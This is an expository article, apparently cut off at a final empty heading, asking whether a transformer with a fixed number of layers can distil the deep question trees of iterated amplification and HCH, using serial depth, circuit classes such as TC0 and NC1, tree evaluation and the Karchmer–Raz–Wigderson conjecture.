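# Can one forward pass replace a deep tree of model calls? Serial depth limits on distillation

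## Question trees, distillation and the forward pass

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to do tasks that are too hard for any person to carry out or judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A machine-learning system needs a training signal, which is some way of telling better answers from worse ones. Nobody can supply one for a task like choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, because human judgement may be far off and evidence about the long-term results takes ten years to arrive. But a person who cannot answer the whole question can usually split it into easier ones. Copies of a model answer the easier questions (amplification), and the model is then trained to give the combined answer directly (distillation).

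The second half assumes that one fast model can capture what a slow tree of model calls works out. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of steps before it produces any output, while the tree can continue for as many steps as the question requires.

### A question in three parts

*Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language account of the method, uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers against attacks. The overseer, at first a person, splits this problem into three sub-questions: what attacks threaten the servers, what attacks threaten the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The overseer gives each sub-question to a copy of the current model, reads the three answers and writes an overall answer.

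The overseer and the model calls together form the amplified system. Christiano and colleagues write H for the overseer, X for the model and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the amplified system. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, the model still has something to learn from them.

Two copies can work on the servers and the routers at the same time, but the third sub-question is about their answers, so no copy can start on it until both have finished. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Its total size is the number of all its steps, including those that can run in parallel. When copies can ask sub-questions of their own, the calls form a question tree, and both numbers can grow.

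Next, in the distillation step, the trainers keep the original question and the overseer's final answer, and train X to produce that answer from the question. After training on enough such pairs, X should answer the question about servers and routers in one go. It can then serve as the assistant in another round, on harder questions.

A person could never answer enough questions for this, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, H′, which learns to imitate how the overseer chooses sub-questions and combines answers. H′ then stands in for the person and generates most of the training data. In their experiments, the overseer was a hard-coded algorithm that needed to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decisions per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples.

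One of the five tasks in those experiments shows how serial a decomposition can be. The model is given a shuffle σ of 64 items and has to say where item x ends up after k shuffles, for k below 64. To find where x lands after 32 shuffles, the overseer first asks where it lands after 16. If the answer is y, the overseer then asks where y lands after another 16, so the second question can't be written until the first is answered. A small transformer, with six layers to process the shuffle and three to answer questions about it, learned to answer directly, without these intermediate questions. It mastered this task and the other four, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers. So distillation into a fixed number of layers can work, at least at this size, on a problem where each step depends on the answer to the one before.

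### HCH, the ideal behind the procedure

Suppose the model imitated the overseer perfectly, and every copy could consult further copies without limit. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) names this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for the post's title. (paulfchristiano is Paul Christiano of the amplification paper, who first posted the definition in 2016.) In the post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh therefore has the machine too, and so does the Hugh he consults.

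Readers of the post asked how such a regress could end. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the chain is infinite and nobody does any work. It ends if Hugh answers the easy questions himself and passes on only questions smaller than the one he received. Christiano conceded that the definition does not determine a unique set of answers when the questions do not shrink in this way.

HCH can't be built exactly, but it can be approximated using a prediction algorithm P. The approximation is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same approximation. paulfchristiano notes that this system cannot be more capable than P, and guessed that it would probably be less capable. If P is a network with a fixed number of layers that must answer in one forward pass, every answer returned up the tree will lack whatever those layers cannot compute.

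### What happens in one forward pass

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) divides the standard design into four parts: an embedding that turns each token into a list of numbers, an encoding of the token's position, a stack of L layers, and an output stage that produces the next token. Each layer contains an attention sub-layer, which lets each position gather information from itself and earlier positions, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which processes each position separately. The model's designers choose L, its depth, before training.

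A forward pass is one run through the stack of layers, from input to output. At layer 5, the computation at a given position can use what layer 4 produced at that position and earlier ones, but nothing from layer 5 or layer 6 at any position. Information therefore moves up one layer at a time. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that it travels at most L steps in a pass through L layers.

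A longer input gives each layer more positions to process at the same time, which adds width but no layers. A model with 60 layers applies the same 60 to a ten-word question and to a hundred-page file.

A transformer can perform more serial steps than one pass allows by writing text and reading it back. After the network produces a token, software appends it to the input and runs the network again. The new pass starts from the first layer, but its input now includes a result that the previous pass needed all its layers to compute. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), this loop is the only way for information in a transformer to get from later layers back to earlier ones. A chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as input, is a deliberate use of this loop. Writing T tokens takes T passes, one after another.

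An answer of several tokens takes several forward passes. He and colleagues proved that any procedure that runs a given transformer a constant number of times still has constant depth. The same theoretical limit therefore applies to an answer of three or four tokens as to a single pass, but not to a chain that grows longer as the questions grow.

### Circuits, size and depth

We can compare a tree of calls with a stack of layers by treating both as circuits, which complexity theory uses to study how much work problems require. A Boolean circuit consists of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each wire carries a bit, and each gate computes a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, of the bits it receives. The circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them lie on the longest route from any input to an output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through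 Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a closely related kind of circuit that suits neural networks better, in which the wires carry numbers and a gate may, for example, add or multiply two of them.

A circuit whose gates each add two numbers can sum eight numbers by keeping a running total. This takes seven additions, and each after the first needs the previous result, so the size and depth are both seven. The circuit can also add the numbers in four pairs, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two. This also takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 additions, but the longest path runs through only three. For n numbers, both methods use n − 1 additions, but pairing reduces the depth from n − 1 to log₂ n, rounded up. With a processor for every gate, the time to finish depends only on the depth.

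*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the same construction for parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person would go from left to right and flip a mental switch at every 1. In the paper's construction, the first layer of a transformer finds the parity of each pair, the second layer finds the parity of each group of four, and so on through log₂ n layers for a string of length n.

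The depth depends on which gates are allowed. A gate that could take all eight numbers at once would compute the sum at depth one, and attention does combine information from all positions in a single operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count log₂ T steps for a sum over T tokens. The analysis by He and colleagues allows a gate to take any number of inputs and treats the whole forward pass as a circuit of constant depth (the class TC0, under their main assumptions about numerical precision). The two conventions suit different purposes, and a depth calculated under one does not apply under the other.

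The depth of a particular procedure can also differ from the depth of the function it computes. A function's circuit depth is the smallest depth of any reasonably small circuit that computes it. Without the size limit, the measure would mean little, since a table listing the answer to every possible input has modest depth but exponential size.

The serial depth of a tree is only an upper limit on the depth its answers require, and the shuffle task shows how far the two can differ. Fully unrolled, the tree for 32 shuffles performs 32 look-ups in a row. A wide circuit can instead compute a table of where all 64 items go after two shuffles, use it to compute the table for four, and reach 32 after five such doublings, with one look-up left to do. The trained transformer may or may not have learned this method, but a tree that looks far too deep for a network may have a shallow equivalent.

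### Three versions of the question

Let T(Q) be the answer that a question tree gives to a question Q, and let f_w(Q) be the answer of a network with weights w and a fixed number of layers. Asking whether the network can replace the tree can mean three things.

The question can be about representation, that is, whether any w satisfies f_w(Q) = T(Q). Theorems about circuits apply here, and they hold for every transformer of the kind they describe, however it was trained. If no such w exists, better data and longer training cannot help.

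Showing that suitable weights exist settles much less, because training still has to find them. The conference paper *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* starts from the observation that theory had explained what deep networks can express but had left open whether gradient-based training, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, makes use of it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) formalises the problem as PAC-distillation and asks how much data and running time it takes to distil a given model. Iterated amplification makes the search harder in one respect, because the training pairs contain a question and a final answer but none of the steps between. The sub-questions must also appear in the training data, so the model learns to answer them, but as separate questions rather than as stages of a larger one.

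We can require that f_w(Q) = T(Q) for every Q, or only that the two agree with high probability when Q is drawn from a distribution of typical questions. These standards can differ greatly. He et al. call a task inherently serial if no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size gets every input right, but they note that such a circuit may still fail on only a vanishing fraction of inputs. On other inherently serial tasks, these circuits do no better than guessing. The right standard depends on the use. For everyday questions, agreement on typical inputs may be enough, but in the servers-and-routers example an attacker can search for the rare input on which the distilled model and the tree disagree.

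Replacing the tree with a distilled model mainly saves computation. In the 2018 experiments, answering one question with the amplified system meant calling both X and H′ between three and ten times, and that was for a single level of sub-questions. The distilled model answers on its own, and Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, it approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the overseer, with the computation needed to run one model. If distillation loses part of what the tree can do, developers have to either accept a weaker model or keep running the extra steps for every question.

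The same paper lists, as an advantage of copies over human teams, that copies can run one after another instead of in parallel. Many tasks may be hard to do in parallel, which the authors say is fine for the amplified system. It is less obviously fine for the distilled model, which has to fit the same work into a fixed number of layers. The authors would probably reply that the model need not follow the tree's steps. They expect it to discard the decomposition, and perhaps to learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Whether such heuristics exist for a given task is the representation question raised earlier.

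Some developers now run question trees without distilling them. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can call itself on a subtask in a fresh context, and only the final answer returns to the caller. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model use a program to split a very long prompt and call itself on the pieces. With GPT-5, this scored a median of 26% higher across their benchmarks than the common method of compacting the context, at comparable cost. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work through the recursive calls, and its results rose by a median of 28%. The trained model still makes these calls every time it runs.

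## How large and how deep a question tree is

Suppose every copy in a question tree asks b sub-questions, except the copies at the bottom, which answer directly. With d levels below the top question, the top level has one call, the next has b, the one after that has b², and the bottom level has bᵈ. For b greater than 1, the total number of calls is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

If each call takes t steps, the total size is t times this number. A step can be any unit that suits the comparison, such as one forward pass.

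The serial depth also depends on when the copies ask. If a copy asks all its sub-questions at once, the subtrees below it can run in parallel. The longest path then has one call per level, and the serial depth is (d + 1)t. If each sub-question depends on the previous answer, the copy has to wait for b subtrees, one after another. Writing S(d) for the serial depth of a tree with d levels below the top, we get

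S(d) = t + b·S(d − 1), with S(0) = t.

So S(1) = t + bt, S(2) = t + bt + b²t, and S(d) is t times the sum above. No two calls can overlap, so the serial depth equals the total size.

With b = 10 and d = 6, the tree has 1,111,111 calls. Its longest path has 7 calls if each copy sends all its questions at once, and all 1,111,111 if each copy sends them one at a time. If a call takes a minute and there are enough copies, the parallel version finishes in seven minutes and the sequential version in a little over two years.

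Most real decompositions fall in between. OpenAI's network-defence example takes two rounds of questions, because only the third question has to wait. With r rounds per copy, r takes the place of b in the recurrence:

| Rounds of questions per copy (b = 10, d = 6) | Calls on the longest path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 127 |
| 3 | 1,093 |
| 5 | 19,531 |
| 10 | 1,111,111 |

The total depth also depends on which copies ask their ten questions in sequence. If only the top copy does, it waits for ten subtrees of depth 6t, and the total is 61t. If only the copies just above the bottom do, the total is 16t.

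### A tree that summarises books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes a tree of model calls that summarised whole novels. The models came from the GPT-3 family and could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the same model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary remained.

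An average book had about 200 passages and about 20 summaries on the next level. Above that, the program joined up to eight summaries at a time, so a typical book needed about three more calls and then a final one. That makes roughly 224 calls across four levels.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so Wu and colleagues also gave the model the earlier summaries from the same level, as many as would fit. The model therefore can't summarize passage 57 until it has summarized passage 56. The longest path runs through all 200 passages and then up three levels, which is about 203 of the 224 calls, compared with four if the passages were independent.

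We can count the same path in forward passes, one per token written. The length limits were 128 tokens for a passage, 192 on the next level and 384 above that. Four independent levels would need at most 1,088 passes in a row, and the chained version needs up to 26,560. Chaining was meant to give the model some context, and it multiplied the serial depth by more than twenty without changing the number of calls.

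Wu and colleagues also described a general procedure for tasks other than summarizing books. The model requests one subtask at a time, so later subtasks can depend on earlier results. This is the fully serial form, and a developer who wants a shallow tree has to depart from it.

They didn't try to distil the tree into a single model that maps a book to its summary. Such a model would have needed a very large context window, and it would have saved little computation, because most of the work was at the bottom of the tree. The larger example also has most of its calls at the bottom level, 1,000,000 of 1,111,111. But a model that summarises a book still has to read the book, whereas the top question in the larger example may be a single sentence, so a distilled model could skip the bottom level.

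It is unclear whether a good summary needs a chain of 203 calls. Wu and colleagues found early in the project that the earlier summaries improved the model's predictions, so some information passes along the chain. Much of it may be simple, such as who the characters are and what has just happened. If the calls passed along only a running count of how often a name appears, adding the counts in pairs would replace the chain with eight rounds. Showing that no shallow network could write the summary would require a lower bound on the depth of the function itself.

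### The tree evaluation problem

In 2009, Stephen Cook and colleagues proposed a problem that keeps only the basic structure of a question tree. Goldreich, in *Solving Tree Evaluation in o(log n · log log n) space*, describes the input as a binary tree of height h. Each leaf holds a string of ℓ bits, and each vertex above the leaves has a function that turns two ℓ-bit strings into one. The task is to find the value at the root.

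The functions can be arbitrary, so the input has to list each one as a table. With h = 10 and ℓ = 8, the tree has 1,023 tables of 65,536 one-byte entries, about 67 megabytes in all. Evaluating it takes ten rounds of lookups. In general, the input length n grows exponentially with h + ℓ, so h and ℓ can each be as large as a constant times log n.

If gates can take any number of inputs, a look-up has constant depth, so a circuit of polynomial size can evaluate the tree in depth proportional to h. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) uses this fact. With two-input gates, a look-up has depth proportional to ℓ, so working level by level takes depth proportional to h × ℓ, which can reach log² n. Putting the problem in NC1, the class of logarithmic-depth circuits, would require merging the levels to reduce this depth to about h + ℓ, and nobody knows how to do that for arbitrary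 tables.

Most research on the problem has measured memory instead of depth. The natural method keeps an unfinished ℓ-bit answer for each of the h levels, which takes h × ℓ bits. Cook and colleagues saw the problem as a candidate for separating P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, from L, those solvable with memory proportional to log n. In several restricted models of computation, solving it requires about log² n bits.

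General algorithms need far less memory. The method James Cook and Ian Mertz present in *Tree Evaluation is in Space O(log n · log log n)* (2024) uses memory proportional to ℓ + h log ℓ. For h = ℓ = 32, ignoring constants, that is 192 bits instead of 1,024. The method adds partial results to data already in memory and restores the data afterwards. Goldreich then reduced the bound slightly further. Cook and Mertz think their result greatly strengthens the case that tree evaluation is in L after all.

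The tradeoff is that the algorithm does not run in polynomial time. In April 2026, Asadi and Cleve announced a faster version in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, but withdrew it within days because of an error.

The saving in memory does not give a shallower circuit either. The standard way to turn an algorithm with s bits of memory into a circuit gives depth proportional to s². Applied to the Cook–Mertz bound, this conversion gives a deeper circuit than evaluating the tree level by level. The Cook–Mertz result does weaken the intuition that an evaluator must keep a separate record for every unfinished level. It is also a reason not to assume that evaluating a tree requires all the resources the obvious method uses.

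### Do the depths of the levels add up?

Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson made a conjecture about circuit depth in 1991. Let D(f) be the smallest depth of any circuit of two-input gates that computes f. For a function f of m bits and a function g of n bits, the composition f ⋄ g receives m blocks of n bits, applies g to each block, and applies f to the m results. In a question tree, m copies would each compute g on one block, and the overseer would apply f to their answers.

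Stacking the two circuits gives a circuit of depth D(f) + D(g). According to the conjecture, no circuit can do much better.

*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains why this matters. A random function of k bits almost certainly has depth at least k/2. Composing such a function with itself d times makes a tree with k branches at every vertex and kᵈ input bits. If depths add, the composition needs depth of about dk/2. When d = k/log k, the number of input bits is n = 2ᵏ, so log n = k. The required depth is about k²/(2 log k), which grows faster than log n.

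For k = 16, this means four levels, 65,536 input bits and a depth of about 32, which is twice the logarithm of the input length. For k = 256, there are 32 levels and a depth of about 4,096, which is sixteen times the logarithm. Evaluating such a tree takes only polynomial time if the table for f is part of the input, so the conjecture would imply that some problems in P lie outside NC1.

Karchmer and Wigderson had earlier found a way to study depth as a conversation between two people. Alice holds an input x with f(x) = 1, and Bob holds an input y with f(y) = 0. They have to find a position where x and y differ. To do this, they can follow a circuit for f from its output back to its inputs, assuming that NOT gates appear only at the inputs. They choose the path so that every gate on it outputs 1 for x and 0 for y. At an OR gate, Alice names an incoming wire that carries 1 for x, and that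 wire must carry 0 for y because all the incoming wires do. At an AND gate, Bob names an incoming wire that carries 0 for y, and that wire must carry 1 for x. Naming a wire takes one bit, and the path ends at a position where x and y differ. Karchmer and Wigderson proved that the smallest number of bits that always suffices is exactly D(f).

For f ⋄ g, the players can first exchange D(f) bits to find a block where g has different values for Alice and Bob, then D(g) bits to find a difference inside that block. To see whether they can skip the first stage, suppose that two corresponding blocks are identical whenever g gives them the same value. Then every difference is in a block where the values of g differ, so finding one also solves the game for f. On other inputs, the players might find a difference in a block where the values of g agree, which a full proof has to cover.

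Researchers have proved several special cases. *KRW Composition Theorems via Lifting* (2020) covers a broad family of inner functions g, in settings that restrict NOT gates. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023) has a related theorem for a stricter game, in which the players must find a difference in a block where the values of g differ. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2024), a separate paper with the same main title, lists further results that replace one or both functions with the universal relation, a harder communication problem.

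The general conjecture was still wide open in 2023. AI systems have since proved many results in complexity theory, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of such work up to 7 October 2026, has no title that mentions this conjecture or tree evaluation. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. That theorem is about the size of circuits that add and multiply, so it does not settle how the depths of Boolean functions combine.

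If the Karchmer–Raz–Wigderson conjecture is true, some question trees have no shallow equivalent. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, so no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size could evaluate the composed trees described above, and distillation into a network with those limits would fail whatever its weights. Cook and Mertz showed that the conjecture would also place some problems in L outside NC1, so a tree could take little memory to evaluate and still have no shallow equivalent. Their algorithm needs only logarithmic memory when ℓ is about log n and h is about log n/log log n, while the conjecture would require a depth of about h × ℓ.

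If the conjecture is false, there are pairs of functions whose composition has a circuit much shallower than their two separate circuits stacked together. That wouldn't by itself give a method for flattening trees, since such shallow circuits might exist only for unusual functions.

Neither outcome would settle the question for a particular tree of model calls. The argument applies only to functions that are hard in the way random functions are, and a person combining three reports on network security probably isn't computing one. It also requires the number of levels to grow with the input, but the book tree usually has four. The model's answers are also too long for tables. A 128-token summary from GPT-3 can carry about 2,000 bits, so a table for a copy that reads two of them would need around 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ entries, and a circuit polynomial in that size would be of no practical use.

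### What idealised trees could answer

HCH, the ideal behind iterated amplification, has no fixed number of levels. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced a way to measure such ideals in their 2018 paper on debate, a method in which two models argue before a human judge. They replaced the judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, assumed that both models play perfectly, and asked which problems the judge would decide correctly. Under these assumptions, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and any amount of time.

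Hubinger (2020) applied the same test to amplification and other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. A proposal accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which an optimal model gives the right answers. The human can consult the model while following the strategy but doesn't have to be able to check the result.

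Polynomially many levels are enough to solve any problem in PSPACE, because every such problem can be written as a logical formula whose variables alternate between "for every value" and "there is a value". A copy that receives the formula asks two sub-questions, one with the first variable set to true and one with it set to false, then combines the answers with AND for "every" and OR for "there is". Thirty variables give 2,147,483,647 calls, but the longest path has only 31 because each copy can ask both questions at once.

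A tree with polynomially many levels and answers of polynomial length also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. One machine can evaluate the tree branch by branch, storing information only about the calls on the current path. This takes polynomial memory, though the running time may be exponential.

Hubinger's proof for HCH uses a different tree, in which each copy asks only one sub-question. Each question contains the complete state of a computer. The human carries out one step of the program and passes the new state to the next copy. A computer with 20 bits of memory can run for about a million steps before it repeats a state, so the chain can be about a million calls long. This version can reach PSPACE only because HCH allows exponentially many levels.

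Hubinger soon found that a tree with so many levels can do more. In the follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, each question gives a step number i and a position j relative to the place where the machine is reading, and asks which symbol is there after step i, so no question has to contain the whole memory. A copy finds the answer by asking about step i − 1. Even an exponentially large number has only polynomially many digits, so the questions stay short while the simulated program runs for exponential time. HCH with ordinary text answers, which Hubinger calls weak HCH, therefore gives access to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time.

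This construction can also produce many more calls than distinct questions. Several calls at one step may repeat the same question about the previous step, so the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A run of 20 steps has fewer than 900 distinct questions. Storing the answers would remove the repeated work but would not shorten the path from step 20 back to step 0.

In strong HCH, questions and answers can also contain pointers to text of any length, which may contain further pointers. The human can follow a pointer to the part that matters and ignore the rest. Hubinger stores the simulated computer's memory as two linked lists that meet where the machine is reading, so each step changes only a few entries however large the memory becomes. This gives access to R, the class of problems that some program is guaranteed to answer eventually.

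| Idealised tree | Number of levels | Problems it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed b, text answers | Proportional to log n | P |
| Text answers | Polynomial in n | PSPACE |
| Text answers (weak HCH) | Exponential in n | EXP |
| Answers with pointers (strong HCH) | Any finite number | R |

In the first row, the tree has only polynomially many calls, so a single polynomial-time human could do all the work alone. Using the tree may save that human years, but it doesn't expand the class of problems that can be solved.

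A commenter on Hubinger's first post objected that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P. Real models would therefore never reach the optimum the proofs assume, and arguments for the safety of optimal models wouldn't apply to them. The commenter had to assume that PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody had proved. The later result for EXP makes that assumption unnecessary, because no polynomial-time machine can solve every problem in EXP. Someone replied that trained models indeed won't be optimal, but that it is still useful to know what would happen if they were.

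The thread also included an objection to describing people with complexity classes at all. A class describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, while a person has a fixed amount of time and memory. One participant could solve any logical satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P.

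## What a fixed number of layers can compute

This kind of analysis suits transformers better than people. A transformer has a fixed number of layers but accepts inputs of many lengths, so we can ask which problems it could solve at every length. Complexity theorists have mostly answered this question by comparing transformers with circuits.

### Six classes of problems

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The classes AC0, TC0 and NC1 limit how the size and depth of these circuits can grow with n. L, P and PSPACE limit the memory or time of an ordinary program.

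| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth and polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Does a text contain an a directly followed by a b? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Does a text contain more b's than a's? |
| NC1 | Logarithmic depth and polynomial size; gates with two inputs | Is (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) true? |
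| L | Memory proportional to log n | Does any path connect two points in a network of two-way links? |
| P | Polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory and any amount of time | Is a formula true if its variables alternate between "for every value" and "there is a value"? |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute the majority of n bits. Researchers have not proved that any other class in the table is strictly larger than the one directly above it.

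The circuit families in the table are uniform, meaning that a program with very little memory can print the circuit for any input length n. Without this condition, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated and have answers built in, so a family could even solve problems that no program can solve. A transformer uses the same weights at every length, so a uniform class is the right comparison.

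### Why a transformer stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in uniform TC0. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, every value inside the network has at most c log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. That is enough to store a position in the text but not the text itself.

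Their proof turns the network into a circuit piece by piece. A function of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a complete table of its values. NOT gates supply the negated bits, each possible input has an AND gate that outputs 1 only for that input, and each output bit has an OR gate that combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. This circuit has depth three for any such function. It needs nᶜ AND gates, which is polynomial in n but can be large, about a million when n = 1,024 and c = 2.

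Attention also has to add n numbers, one from each position. A table can't do this because n numbers together have too many possible values, and circuits with two-input gates would need at least log₂ n levels. Majority gates need fewer levels because, with some constant inputs added, each gate can test whether at least k of its wires carry a 1, for any chosen k.

To add 3, 1 and 2, a circuit can write the numbers as 111, 100 and 110, using three wires for each. Nine gates then test in parallel whether the rows together contain at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to nine. The first six gates output 1 and the other three output 0, so the sum is six. A few more gates convert this pattern to binary. For whole numbers of c log₂ n bits, each row needs about nᶜ wires, so the circuit stays polynomial in size. Floating-point numbers need a more careful construction, but Merrill and Sabharwal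 show that a circuit can also compute their rounded sum in constant depth, which they write as d⊕.

One transformer layer now becomes five stages:

1. Tables compute how strongly each position attends to every other position.
2. A sum gives the total of these scores for each position.
3. Tables divide each score by the total and multiply it by the content of the position it refers to.
4. A second sum adds up the results.
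5. A table applies the feed-forward sub-layer.

The circuit performs each stage for all positions at once. Three tables of depth three and two sums have a combined depth of 9 + 2d⊕. The token embeddings need one more table, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + L(9 + 2d⊕).

For 60 layers the depth is 543 + 120d⊕, which is constant because it does not depend on the input length n. A program can print the circuit while storing little more than the current layer, the current position and n, so the circuit family is uniform.

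Merrill and Sabharwal link this limit to the high parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at large scale. They suspect that any equally parallel architecture has similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

### Higher and lower precision

More precise arithmetic does not help much. In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) showed that the result still holds if the number of bits per value grows as any polynomial in n. A 1,000-token input could then use a million bits per value.

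Tables no longer work at that size, since a million-bit number has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Chiang relies on earlier proofs that TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide such numbers, and can multiply n of them together. The circuits compute exponentials and square roots using series with polynomially many terms. To add floating-point numbers of very different sizes, the circuit groups those of similar size and adds up each group exactly. It needs only the two groups with the largest totals, because the others are too small to affect the rounded result.

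If the number of bits stays constant while n grows, the limit drops to AC0, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). The weights in an attention head add up to 1, and a format with p bits has a smallest positive number, so only a limited number of positions can receive any weight. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives an upper bound of 2^(2^p) positions. On a longer text, a head can't average over every position, and transformers use that average to count and take majority votes.

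With common 16-bit number formats, this happens only at very long input lengths. In the same paper, the limit for evenly spread attention is about 10⁴² tokens with bfloat16 and about 10⁸ with ordinary 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers it is only about 2,000. Logarithmic precision is therefore usually the more realistic model, even though real hardware uses a fixed number of bits.

### Problems that seem to need more depth

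The standard candidate for a problem outside TC0 is finding the combined effect of a list of n rearrangements of five objects. This is called the word problem for the group S5 if the list can include any of the 120 possible rearrangements, and for the group A5 if it can include only the 60 that take an even number of swaps. The shuffle task in the amplification experiments repeated one shuffle k times, but here every step can be different.

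A circuit with two-input gates can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in the earlier sum of eight numbers. Each combination is a look-up in a 120 × 120 table, so the depth is proportional to log n and the problem is in NC1. In 1986 David Barrington proved the converse, that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a word problem over five objects.

Barrington's proof represents the bit 0 by leaving the objects alone and the bit 1 by a cycle that moves all five. To compute x AND y, it applies the cycle for x, then the cycle for y, then undoes the cycle for x, then the cycle for y. If either bit is 0, its two moves do nothing and the other two cancel. If both are 1, the four moves don't cancel, provided the cycles are well chosen. For example, with 1→2→3→4→5→1 for x and 1→3→5→4→2→1 for y, the four moves together give 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is again a cycle of all five, so the next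 gate can use it after the objects are relabelled.

A NOT gate takes one extra fixed rearrangement, and AND and NOT together give OR. Each level of the circuit makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about n² rearrangements. The construction fails with four objects or fewer, because nesting these do-and-undo sequences soon leaves every object where it started. TC0 circuits can solve the word problem for rearrangements of so few objects.

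If TC0 circuits could solve the word problem for S5 or A5, they could therefore solve everything in NC1. Evaluating a logical formula with known inputs is also complete for NC1, so every problem in the class reduces to it. Chiang points out the odd consequence that a transformer can check whether the brackets in such a formula match but, unless TC0 = NC1, can't evaluate formulas of every length in one pass.

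Following a path through a network is at least as hard. A list of n rearrangements can be drawn as a network with n + 1 columns of five points, where each rearrangement connects one column to the next. An object's final position is the end of the path from its starting point. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a reduction of this kind for a simple task. The model receives the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, plus a starting point, and has to name the last point on the starting point's chain. Following the chain one link at a time is easy, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers can do the task in one pass for chains of every length.

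Different exclusions need different conjectures:

| Problem | Complete for | One pass cannot solve it at every length if |
|---|---|---|
| Word problem for S5 or A5; evaluating a formula | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connectivity in a network of two-way links | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Evaluating a circuit | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a formula has a solution | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |

TC0 ≠ NC1 implies all the conditions below it, because each larger class contains NC1. The reverse doesn't hold. If TC0 equaled NC1, a single pass might be able to track five objects but still be unable to evaluate a general circuit.

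*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) studies a problem that closely resembles a question tree. Each leaf holds a yes or a no, and each vertex above the leaves takes the majority value of its three children. Evaluating the tree is in NC1, and proving that it is outside TC0 would separate the two classes.

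Such a proof already exists for monotone threshold circuits, a weaker kind of circuit with no NOT gates or negative weights. For every t ≥ 2, there is a tree of t alternating AND and OR levels that these circuits can't evaluate with t − 1 levels unless they are exponentially large. This theorem doesn't carry over to transformers, because they use negative weights and, as Liu and colleagues note, general threshold circuits can evaluate such trees with far fewer levels.

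They also trained four-layer transformers on majority trees with random leaves. Accuracy was 79.7% with 27 leaves and 68.4% with 729. A small network that saw only the proportion of yeses did equally well, so the transformers had probably learned to estimate that proportion instead of evaluating the tree. When the training also included the answers to subtrees, accuracy became nearly perfect for 27 and 81 leaves, so the original failure at those sizes probably came from the training signal, not from a lack of layers.

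### The state of the conjectures in late 2026

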